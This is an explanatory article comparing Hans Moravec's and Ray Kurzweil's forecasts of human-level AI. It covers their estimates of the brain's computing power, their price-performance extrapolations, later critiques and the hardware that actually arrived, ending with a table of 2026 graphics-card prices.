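# Ray Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's forecasts of human-level AI from computing power

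## What did Moravec and Kurzweil each forecast?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are probably the best-known people to make compute-based forecasts, which predict when AI will gain a capability from when enough computing for it will be available. Each estimated how much computing the human brain does, worked out when a machine that fast would become cheap, and used that date to help predict when machines would think as well as people do. Moravec published the first of their forecasts in 1978, and Kurzweil published the most recent in 2024.

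Moravec was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, according to Elon University's collection of old technology predictions. His interest in computing power began in the 1970s, while he was writing a thesis at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a mobile robot that steered by camera. In the preface to his second book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that each picture had about a million points. Just accessing every point took the laboratory's computer seconds, finding a few extended patterns took minutes, and matching the views from two eyes took hours. Human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. Moravec decided that existing computers were about a million times too slow, while John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, held that they lacked only the right programs. Moravec made his argument in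 an essay that the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought in 1978, and the essay grew into the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998).

Kurzweil came to the subject as an entrepreneur. Zacks (2000) credited him with an electronic keyboard, a machine that reads text aloud to blind people, and voice-recognition software. His forecasts appear in three books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and in a 2001 essay on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technologies such as computing improve exponentially, at a rate that itself rises.

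### The argument they share

Plenty of other people have reasoned the same way. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, collected the published analyses she could find, about half of them extrapolated hardware, usually to some notion of human equivalence. The pattern that Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, describes fits both men:

1. Estimate the computing speed that is enough to do what a human brain does (the brain estimate).
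2. Extrapolate price-performance, meaning how much computing speed a fixed sum buys.
3. Read off the year when the chosen sum buys the brain estimate.

If price-performance doubles at a steady rate, the calculation fits on one line:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ speed the money buys now)

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec put a 1997 personal computer at a little over 100 MIPS and the brain at 100 million MIPS, a gap of about a million times, or 20 doublings. A personal computer would match the brain around 2017 if computing power doubled every year, the pace he saw in the 1990s, or around 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s.

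The logarithm is what made the method attractive, I suspect to its authors as much as to its readers.

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years at the rates above. Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that even errors of orders of magnitude shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years. This holds only while the doubling continues.

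Moravec and Kurzweil use different units. Moravec usually uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil uses calculations per second, or cps, for both computers and brains, and locates the brain's calculations mainly in the connections between neurons. The usual unit today is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. None of these units converts exactly into another, so a factor of two or three between figures in different units means little. An instruction may multiply two numbers or only fetch one from memory, and anyone estimating the brain's computing power has to guess how much arithmetic a connection between neurons is equivalent to.

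What comes out of the formula is a hardware date, the year when a machine of a stated price should reach the brain estimate. A capability date is the year when the forecaster expects machines to perform at human level, and for that somebody also has to write, train or copy the software. Both men knew the difference. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in the 2001 essay. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, even pictured a potentially human-equivalent computer standing "dormant now for lack of a program to run". (In that passage, the missing program is a copy of the reader's own mind.)

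### The forecasts and their dates

Moravec's main statement of his forecast in the 1990s, apart from *Robot*, is *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper he wrote just before the book. The forecasts below include those from the paper.

| Year | Work | Brain estimate | Machine price | Hardware date | Capability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Moravec, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* | 4 × 10^13 bits per second, or about a million PDP-10 computers | $1 million | about 1988 | about 1988, if software keeps pace |
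| 1988 | Moravec, *Mind Children* | 10^13 operations per second | $10 million; $1,000 | before 2010; by 2030 | about 2028 to 2038 |
| 1998 | Moravec, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and *Robot* | 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS) | $1,000 | 2020s | about 2040 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2 × 10^16 cps | $1,000 | about 2020 | 2029 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* | 2 × 10^16 cps | $1,000 | 2023, and also about 2020 | within a few decades |
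| 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 10^16 cps | $1,000 | about 2020 | 2029 |
| 2024 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 10^14 cps | existing supercomputers | already passed | 2029 |

Moravec's 1978 forecast is the boldest, and the one that does not separate hardware from capability. It measures computing power in bits per second, his own measure of how many different states a machine can move into in a given time. About $1,000 then bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, so $1 million bought a thousand of these small computers. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that $1 million would then buy the equivalent of a million of them. If software kept pace, he expected thinking machines to begin to appear in the same ten years and to fall to the price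 of a pocket calculator fifteen years later.

Moravec later remembered these numbers differently. In the 1998 preface he wrote that the article had called for billions of dollars of hardware. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gave the 1970s brain estimate as 10^12 operations per second and the price as a few billion dollars, spent on an Apollo-scale project. The discrepancies are smaller than they look, because a PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so a million of them come to roughly 10^12 instructions per second, and a million small computers at 1978 prices would have cost $1 billion. But Moravec forecast a price of $1 million for ten years later.

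By 1998 Moravec was giving separate dates for the hardware and for humanlike robots. In the paper, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 and that humanlike robots would become possible before the middle of the century. The publisher's description of *Robot* (1998) is more definite, predicting human-level intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. Moravec himself thought his schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

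Price matters in these forecasts because Moravec did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer for human-level AI. He estimated that the largest machines of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason to use one to make a single artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

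Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives two dates for when $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain. A list of milestones gives "around the year 2023", while a later passage gives around 2020 for personal computers. The first date comes from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers, which reaches 2 × 10^16 cps, the figure for one brain, in late 2023. For 2020 the same formula gives about 10^15 cps, or about 6 percent of a brain. The 2020 date looks like a holdover, because Kurzweil introduced it as being in line with his earlier predictions.

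In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. To pass, a machine has to convince people through conversation that it is human. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that he also bet on 2029 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The year 2045, often associated with him, is his date for the singularity, a rupture in human history that he expected when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all of human intelligence today. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that calculation starts from $1,000 buying 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, a more cautious pace than a 2020 hardware date would suggest.

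In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 200 times the figure Moravec had given the year before. Computing power per dollar would have to double seven or eight more times to reach Kurzweil's figure. Yet he expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain at about the same time as Moravec did, and he expected human-level AI about a decade sooner. This is because the two men projected different price curves for computing and allowed different amounts of time for software.

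### What *Mind Children* predicted

The 1988 row of the table is the contested one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, used it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as part of an attack on brain-based forecasting. He wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec announces that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". The character reasons that the brain runs at 10^13 operations per second, that supercomputers will match it by about 2010, and that strong AI should therefore arrive around then. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that the real Moravec was nearly right about supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2008. On this account, Moravec's book is a warning against such forecasts, because the hardware arrived about when he predicted and the AI did not.

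The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence he thought the date came from, in which Moravec expects supercomputers costing $10 million to reach the "10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10^13 operations per second) before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to catch up by 2030. Both dates are for hardware, and Christiano took the implied forecast for AI's transformative effects to be somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

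Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecasting researcher, passed on a reader's claim that Moravec predicts "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 of the book, meaning intelligent machines by 2028 and not just the hardware for them. Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and read the forecast slightly differently. He took Moravec to predict human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The passage he quoted for the second claim is milder than his summary. In it, Moravec expects robots in 50 years to reason astonishingly better than humans, but to have perceptual and motor abilities "comparable to ours".

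The publisher's descriptions differ in the same way. The description of *Mind Children* (1988) forecasts human equivalence within forty years. The description of the 1990 paperback forecasts that machines will equal humans within fifty years, in perception and action as well as reasoning. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec later summarized his forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. The sentence that Christiano quoted gives the price as $1,000, so Moravec either misremembered it or rounded it. A capability date of 2028 to 2038 fits all these forecasts, but 2010 does not.

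The writer Gwern also took Moravec's side, arguing that he had forecast only cheap hardware in the 2020s and treated it as a prerequisite for research, without committing to how long the research would take. This describes the 1998 paper better than the 1988 book. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that Moravec may have revised his argument after ten more years had passed, but that doesn't apply to Christiano's quotation, which comes from 1988.

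The 2010 reading has some support. The book gives that year for a machine that Moravec considered powerful enough, which implies strong AI in 2010 if AI follows at once from sufficient hardware. Moravec had made nearly that inference in 1978. But he recalled in 2004 that an AI supercomputer already seemed unlikely to him by the mid-1980s, when he was planning the book. That would explain why he extended the price curve to personal computers.

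The earlier date has spread anyway. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Moravec's 1988 forecast under 2010, and *Hans Moravec*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a 2022 post from the blog saying that he "predicted human-level AI by 2010". Readers who see the forecast in this form will think it failed more than a decade ago, although the forecast Moravec published does not start to come due until 2028.

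## How did each estimate the computing power of the brain?

Moravec and Kurzweil both said the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections between them, but the estimates of its computing power that they published in 1998 and 1999 differ by a factor of 200. Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do what the brain does, while Kurzweil counted how many events could take place in it.

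### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did something similar. As Moravec described it in the 1998 paper, the retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. Each fiber covers one patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). The calculation goes as follows:

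1. A million fibers make a million detections per image.
2. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

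Moravec knew from his own robots how much computing a detection takes. His multiplication by 100,000 is less certain, because it assumes that a cubic millimeter of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimeter of retina. The ratio of their volumes is also imprecise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which makes at most 0.05 cubic centimeters. The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimeters, so a retina of that maximum size would give a ratio of only 30,000, though a factor of three hardly matters in an estimate like this.

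Whether one scales by volume at all matters much more. In *Mind Children*, the retina already required a billion operations per second, but the whole brain required only 10^13. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeated those figures, comparing a retina to one Cray 2 supercomputer and a brain to ten thousand of them. In 2004, Moravec explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume for *Robot* because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the total to 10^14.

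That explanation doesn't quite fit his numbers. The 1998 paper's neuron counts, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, give a ratio of 1,000 and a total of 10^12. To reach 10^13, he must have multiplied by 10,000. He may have assumed more neurons in 1988, or he may have compromised between the ratio by neuron count and the ratio by volume, since 10,000 is midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The two ratios in the 1998 paper differ by a factor of 100, which suggests how uncertain the scaling is.

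One of Moravec's two cross-checks on his total of 100 million MIPS used memory. Computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If each connection in the brain stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches the total at that ratio. Moravec thought the ratio held because people prefer computers that work at a human pace. But he listed machines that depart from it, such as audio processors, so the match is suggestive at most.

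### The Deep Blue check

Moravec's other check used chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS, but its specialized chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, which is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he concluded that the near parity between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the retina estimate.

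Moravec's chess comparison assumes most of what it ought to confirm. He gave no separate evidence for the efficiency of 1/30, the number that makes the two estimates agree. An efficiency of 1/3,000 would have supported an estimate of about 10 billion MIPS for the brain, close to the figure Kurzweil published the next year. In 1991 Moravec wrote that average computers were a million times less capable than people at perception and movement but about equal to them at chess, which implies that people apply only about a millionth of their computing power to chess.

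The check also assumes that good chess takes about as much computing as Deep Blue used, but a cleverer program might need far less. So Deep Blue is compatible with almost any brain estimate above 3 million MIPS, and with lower ones if Kasparov's methods needed less computing than the machine's.

### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil's original method is shorter. Kurzweil set it out in the 2001 essay as a single multiplication:

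10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil called these numbers "conservatively high", a description that fits only the rate of 200 per second. In his 2005 book, he based the same rate on a reset time of five milliseconds, the time a connection needs before it can work again. Two hundred per second is therefore a maximum, and his calculation assumes that every connection in the brain works at this maximum rate all the time.

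Real neurons fire much less often. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which estimates how much communication happens inside the brain, assumes that an average neuron sends only 0.1 to 2 spikes (electrical pulses) per second. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 connections, that gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second. Counting one calculation per signal, as Kurzweil did, then gives a figure close to Moravec's. AI Impacts describes its estimate as relatively independent of earlier ones because it measures communication rather than computation. This is true for Moravec's estimate, but Kurzweil also multiplied the number of connections by a rate.

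Kurzweil's assumption of one calculation per signal is also a guess, and it gives each neuron far more computation than Moravec's method does. Divided among 100 billion neurons, Moravec's total comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, while Kurzweil's comes to 200,000 calculations. Moravec conceded that 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating individual ones.

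Programmers had found ways to detect edges and motion, as the retina does, without imitating what happens at each connection between neurons. If similar shortcuts exist for the rest of the brain, Kurzweil's estimate is much too high. Moravec's may be too low if machines can match people only by imitating every connection.

### Kurzweil's switch to Moravec's method

By 2005 Kurzweil had largely adopted Moravec's method. In his new book, he estimated the computing power needed to reproduce what each of three parts of the nervous system does, then scaled each estimate up to the whole brain.

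| Part reproduced | Computing needed | Multiplied by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina (Moravec) | 10^9 instructions per second | 75,000, by weight | about 10^14 |
| Regions that locate sounds (Lloyd Watts, a builder of hearing models) | 10^11 cps | 1,000, by neuron count | about 10^14 |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10^8 cps | 10 million, by neuron count | about 10^15 |

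Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as a sign that the approach worked. He then chose a more conservative figure of 10^16 calculations per second (cps), because the study of how brain regions work was at an early stage. He separately estimated 10^19 cps for copying a particular person's mind, including their memories and personality. This might require simulating parts of individual neurons, at about 1,000 calculations for each signal through a connection.

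The retina estimate in the table is Moravec's, with a slightly different ratio. Kurzweil's 10^16 is therefore partly Moravec's 10^14 with a safety margin added, so the two men's later figures are not independent evidence.

The other two estimates are more independent, but they share the scaling problem. Kurzweil wrote that the regions Watts modeled contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the multiplier can be at most 1,000, and a larger share would lower the total. The cerebellum estimate is probably too low. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of Kurzweil's latest book, notes that the cerebellum has three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Its neurons must therefore be small, and Moravec had stopped scaling by neuron count for that reason. Scaling the same simulation by volume gives about 7.5 × 10^15 cps, nearly Kurzweil's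 cautious figure.

According to the same review, *The Singularity Is Nearer* lowers the estimate to 10^14, matching Moravec's 1998 figure. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes an earlier calculation by Kurzweil that gave the same number. In a 2012 book, he described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a collection of "pattern recognizers". He allowed each recognizer 3,000 calculations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, which gives a total of 10^14 calculations per second if there are about 300 million recognizers. His original multiplication would also give 10^14 if each connection worked once per second instead of 200 times.

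Kurzweil may also have felt less need for a margin by 2024. According to the reviewer, he wrote that if 10^14 is not enough, computers will soon afterward be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

### Sandberg's objections to the retina

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and others commented on the paper and Moravec replied. Sandberg thought the estimates of brain capacity looked "fairly robust", but gave several reasons to doubt them.

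He argued that the retina is a poor stand-in for the rest of the brain because it is highly optimized and has a repetitive structure. It also has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He wasn't sure whether his figure for the brain was too high or too low. The retina may have evolved unusually dense computing because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. If so, his figure is too high. But other parts of the brain don't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

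Sandberg also rejected scaling by volume, because the tissues differ too much, and proposed going back to neuron counts. He said the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's 100 million would be 10 to 100 times too large, not too small.

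Moravec argued for measuring brain tissue by volume rather than neuron count. He reasoned that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large, so evolution should favor getting the most computing from each bit of tissue, however many cells it contains. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 connections each. This is a reasonable case for using volume, but it does not show that retina and cortex do the same amount of computing per cubic millimeter.

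Sandberg's own estimate anticipated Kurzweil's. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 spikes per second they carry 10^16 spikes per second. Counting one instruction per spike gives 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting such events is not very useful, because a circuit's structure can make a huge difference to how much useful computation they produce. He said that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He had thought otherwise in the 1970s, when he based his first estimate on a comparison of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits.

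### Later estimates

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to answer the question. He wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using brain estimates to forecast the cost of training advanced AI. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. The minimum needed could be much lower than his estimate.

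Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method and Kurzweil's original approach the mechanistic method. He gave more weight to the second, in a more careful form than Kurzweil's. The mechanistic method asks how much computing it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and the answer depends heavily on the detail. For deciding when each of 100 billion neurons should fire, Carlsmith compared models such as these:

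- The simple unit common in artificial neural networks needs one operation every 10 milliseconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns, needs 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, needs 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

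Carlsmith estimated that signals passing through the connections between neurons account for 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His best guess was that learning would not push the total outside that range, though he considered learning one of the largest uncertainties. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low numbers.

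In his report, Carlsmith criticized both men's methods. He discounted estimates based on the retina partly because it differs from the rest of the brain, as Sandberg had said, and partly because nobody knows how much computing would fully reproduce what the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers, though he considered this weak evidence. He observed that many of the estimates that count signals assume firing rates that are too high. He added that these estimates all share one approach, so if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

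Moravec's 10^13 and 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^16 and 2 × 10^16 all fall within Carlsmith's range, allowing for the difference in units, but that range spans a factor of 10,000, so an estimate could easily fall within it. Moravec's later figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's 10^15, and Kurzweil's 2005 figure is ten times Carlsmith's.

Several newer works start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for a human mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude to account for the brain's efficiency. The result is 10^24 operations per year, or about 3 × 10^16 per second, which is slightly above Kurzweil's first figure.

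Higher estimates usually come from modeling the brain in more detail or assuming that it works at full speed. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives one estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time a neuron fires and uses the maximum firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, so it has the same upward bias as Kurzweil's multiplication. Estimates for emulating a brain, meaning simulating its structure on a computer, vary much more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kurzweil's 10^19 was his attempt at an estimate for emulation, but Moravec's figures were never meant for that purpose.

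*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures a civilization's computing in brains, gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for one brain and says the question has "no canonical answer". Moravec's 10^14 is below that range. Its central estimate is 10^16, which is the same as Kurzweil's 2005 figure and a hundred times the one he uses now.

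## How did they get from the brain estimate to a date, and what happened?

To turn a brain estimate into a date, Kurzweil and Moravec each also had to estimate how fast computing would get cheaper and how long the software would take. They disagreed about both, but their hardware dates were within a few years of each other, so most of the gap between their final dates comes from their software estimates.

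### Two price curves

Moravec charted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. It grew a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the 1990s. Moravec saw hints in the chart of even shorter doubling times, but his date of "before 2030" doesn't rely on them, because even the 1980s pace would have been fast enough to meet it.

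He also had an answer for people who expected the trend to stop. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers had warned that chips were close to their limits, and progress then sped up. Moravec gave similar warnings from 1996 little weight. He expected existing techniques to last another decade, after which components exploiting the wave behavior of electrons would gradually take over. (They didn't. Chipmakers went on refining ordinary transistors.)

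Kurzweil used 49 machines and found much the same pattern, with doublings every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. But he treated the shortening as a law and projected it forward. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, derives it from three assumptions:

- Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers.
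- That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by spending on computers.
- Spending grows exponentially.

With constant spending, the first two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. Growing spending makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, so the result is a double exponential. Kurzweil fitted this curve to his twentieth-century machines:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

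For 2000, the inner exponent is 1, so the outer exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4.

| Year | Outer exponent | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.06 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 years |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 years |

The acceleration contributes less to Kurzweil's forecast than its prominence suggests. If computing power per dollar had kept doubling every 1.2 years, as it did in 2000, $1,000 would have bought his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2027 instead of 2023. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the fast pace of the 1990s would last.

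The next table applies different paces to both men's brain estimates. The steady rates start from Moravec's 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997.

| Pace | $1,000 buys 10^14 (Moravec) | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 2027 | 2038 |
| Doubling every year | 2017 | 2025 |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2016 | 2023 |

Kurzweil's brain estimate is higher than Moravec's, but his faster curve reaches it before the 18-month pace reaches Moravec's estimate.

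### How 2025 became 2020

In 2005 Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2025, slightly later than the 2023 in his appendix. He then argued that this could happen by about 2020, for two reasons. Chips built for one repetitive kind of calculation, like those that draw moving images in video games, could raise price-performance a thousandfold, which he equated to eight years of progress. And at least 99 percent of the capacity of computers on the internet was idle, so using it could add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

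Kurzweil's argument about chips was good, and AI developers did turn to graphics chips for much the reason he gave. But he may have counted part of the gain twice. He had noted in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward already assumed a type of calculation at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind, and he used the same formula in 2005.

The argument about idle computers doesn't work. Kurzweil's curve is already based on each machine's full speed, so one owner can gain the use of 99 other machines only if 99 other owners go without. He seems to have discounted both gains heavily anyway, since together they come to a factor of at least 100,000, which would have put the hardware date before 2010 on his curve.

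### The software schedules

Kurzweil's main plan for the software was to copy the brain. He wrote in 2005 that the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware. He based its date on another exponential trend, the resolution of brain scanning, which he reckoned was doubling every year. He therefore expected researchers to understand all of the brain's several hundred regions within two decades and to have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

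In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described slicing a frozen brain and examining it layer by layer, but he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries. He expected such robots by 2030, a year after he expected the software they were supposed to help produce. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he still thought the robots were at least a couple of decades away and expected researchers to have largely mastered the software by 2029.

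Moravec expected engineers to work their way up through the animal kingdom. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, perhaps by 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, given a program for it |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learn from signals of success and failure |
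| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth, by about 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstract and generalize |

Moravec argued that this route needed no great theories, since evolution had managed without any. He expected sales of factory vehicles and then robot vacuum cleaners to provide the money and experience needed for more capable machines. The fourth generation needs 20,000 times the computing power of the first, which is about 14 doublings over 30 years, or one every two years. That is half the pace he saw in the 1990s, so he evidently did not expect hardware to hold robots back.

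Kurzweil assumed that matching the brain would take much more computing power than Moravec estimated, but he still gave the earlier date. He thought engineers could copy the brain's existing design, while Moravec expected them to develop and sell three kinds of less capable robot first. The dates are also for somewhat different achievements. Kurzweil's 2029 is chiefly for a machine that passes as human in conversation, and Moravec's 2040 is for one that also sees, moves and handles objects like a person.

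Moravec had the better evidence that ability follows computing power. His 1998 paper listed what vision programs had managed at each speed. They could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS, and 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of space. He attributed AI's long record of disappointment to a lack of computing power. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, so a typical program still had only about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and steer cars.

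This is a reasonable explanation of the decades of slow progress. It does not show how long software takes to catch up once the hardware is available, and neither man had much evidence on that.

### What happened to the hardware

The supercomputer forecasts did well. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million machine to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 by connecting 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine called System X. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it at 1.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s on the standard test. The trade magazine GCN (2004) put the cost at $5.2 million, while Moravec remembered about $6 million.

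So the hardware arrived more than six years earlier than forecast, at about half the price. The two faster machines in the ranking each cost over ten times as much, according to Virginia Tech Magazine. The 2008 date in Yudkowsky's footnote for supercomputers reaching this speed is at least five years too late.

Kurzweil's date for the largest machines was close too. In 2005 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^16 cps early in the next decade. Japan's K computer did so in November 2011, at 1.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) calls it the first system to pass that mark. His bolder 2001 forecast, that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010, was too early. Even the K computer had only about half the 2 × 10^16 cps he had thought necessary.

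The forecasts for $1,000 machines are harder to check, because the answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on what people actually pay. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card is a fair test, since it launched at $999. It has 10,752 arithmetic units, each performing two operations per cycle at about 2.6 billion cycles per second. This gives 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, a common standard for such comparisons. With 4-bit numbers, which are very coarse but precise enough to run some AI models, the card performs about 9 × 10^14 operations per second.

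The card no longer costs $999. Its lowest-ever US price was $929, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot (2026) compared prices in ten countries and found that graphics cards were cheapest in November 2025. Prices then climbed, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35 percent jump in three months. By late October 2026 the RTX 5080 had reached $2,000 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*).

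| Price of the card | 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000 | 4-bit operations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $929, the lowest on record | 6.1 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 |
| $2,000, October 2026 | 2.8 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^14 |

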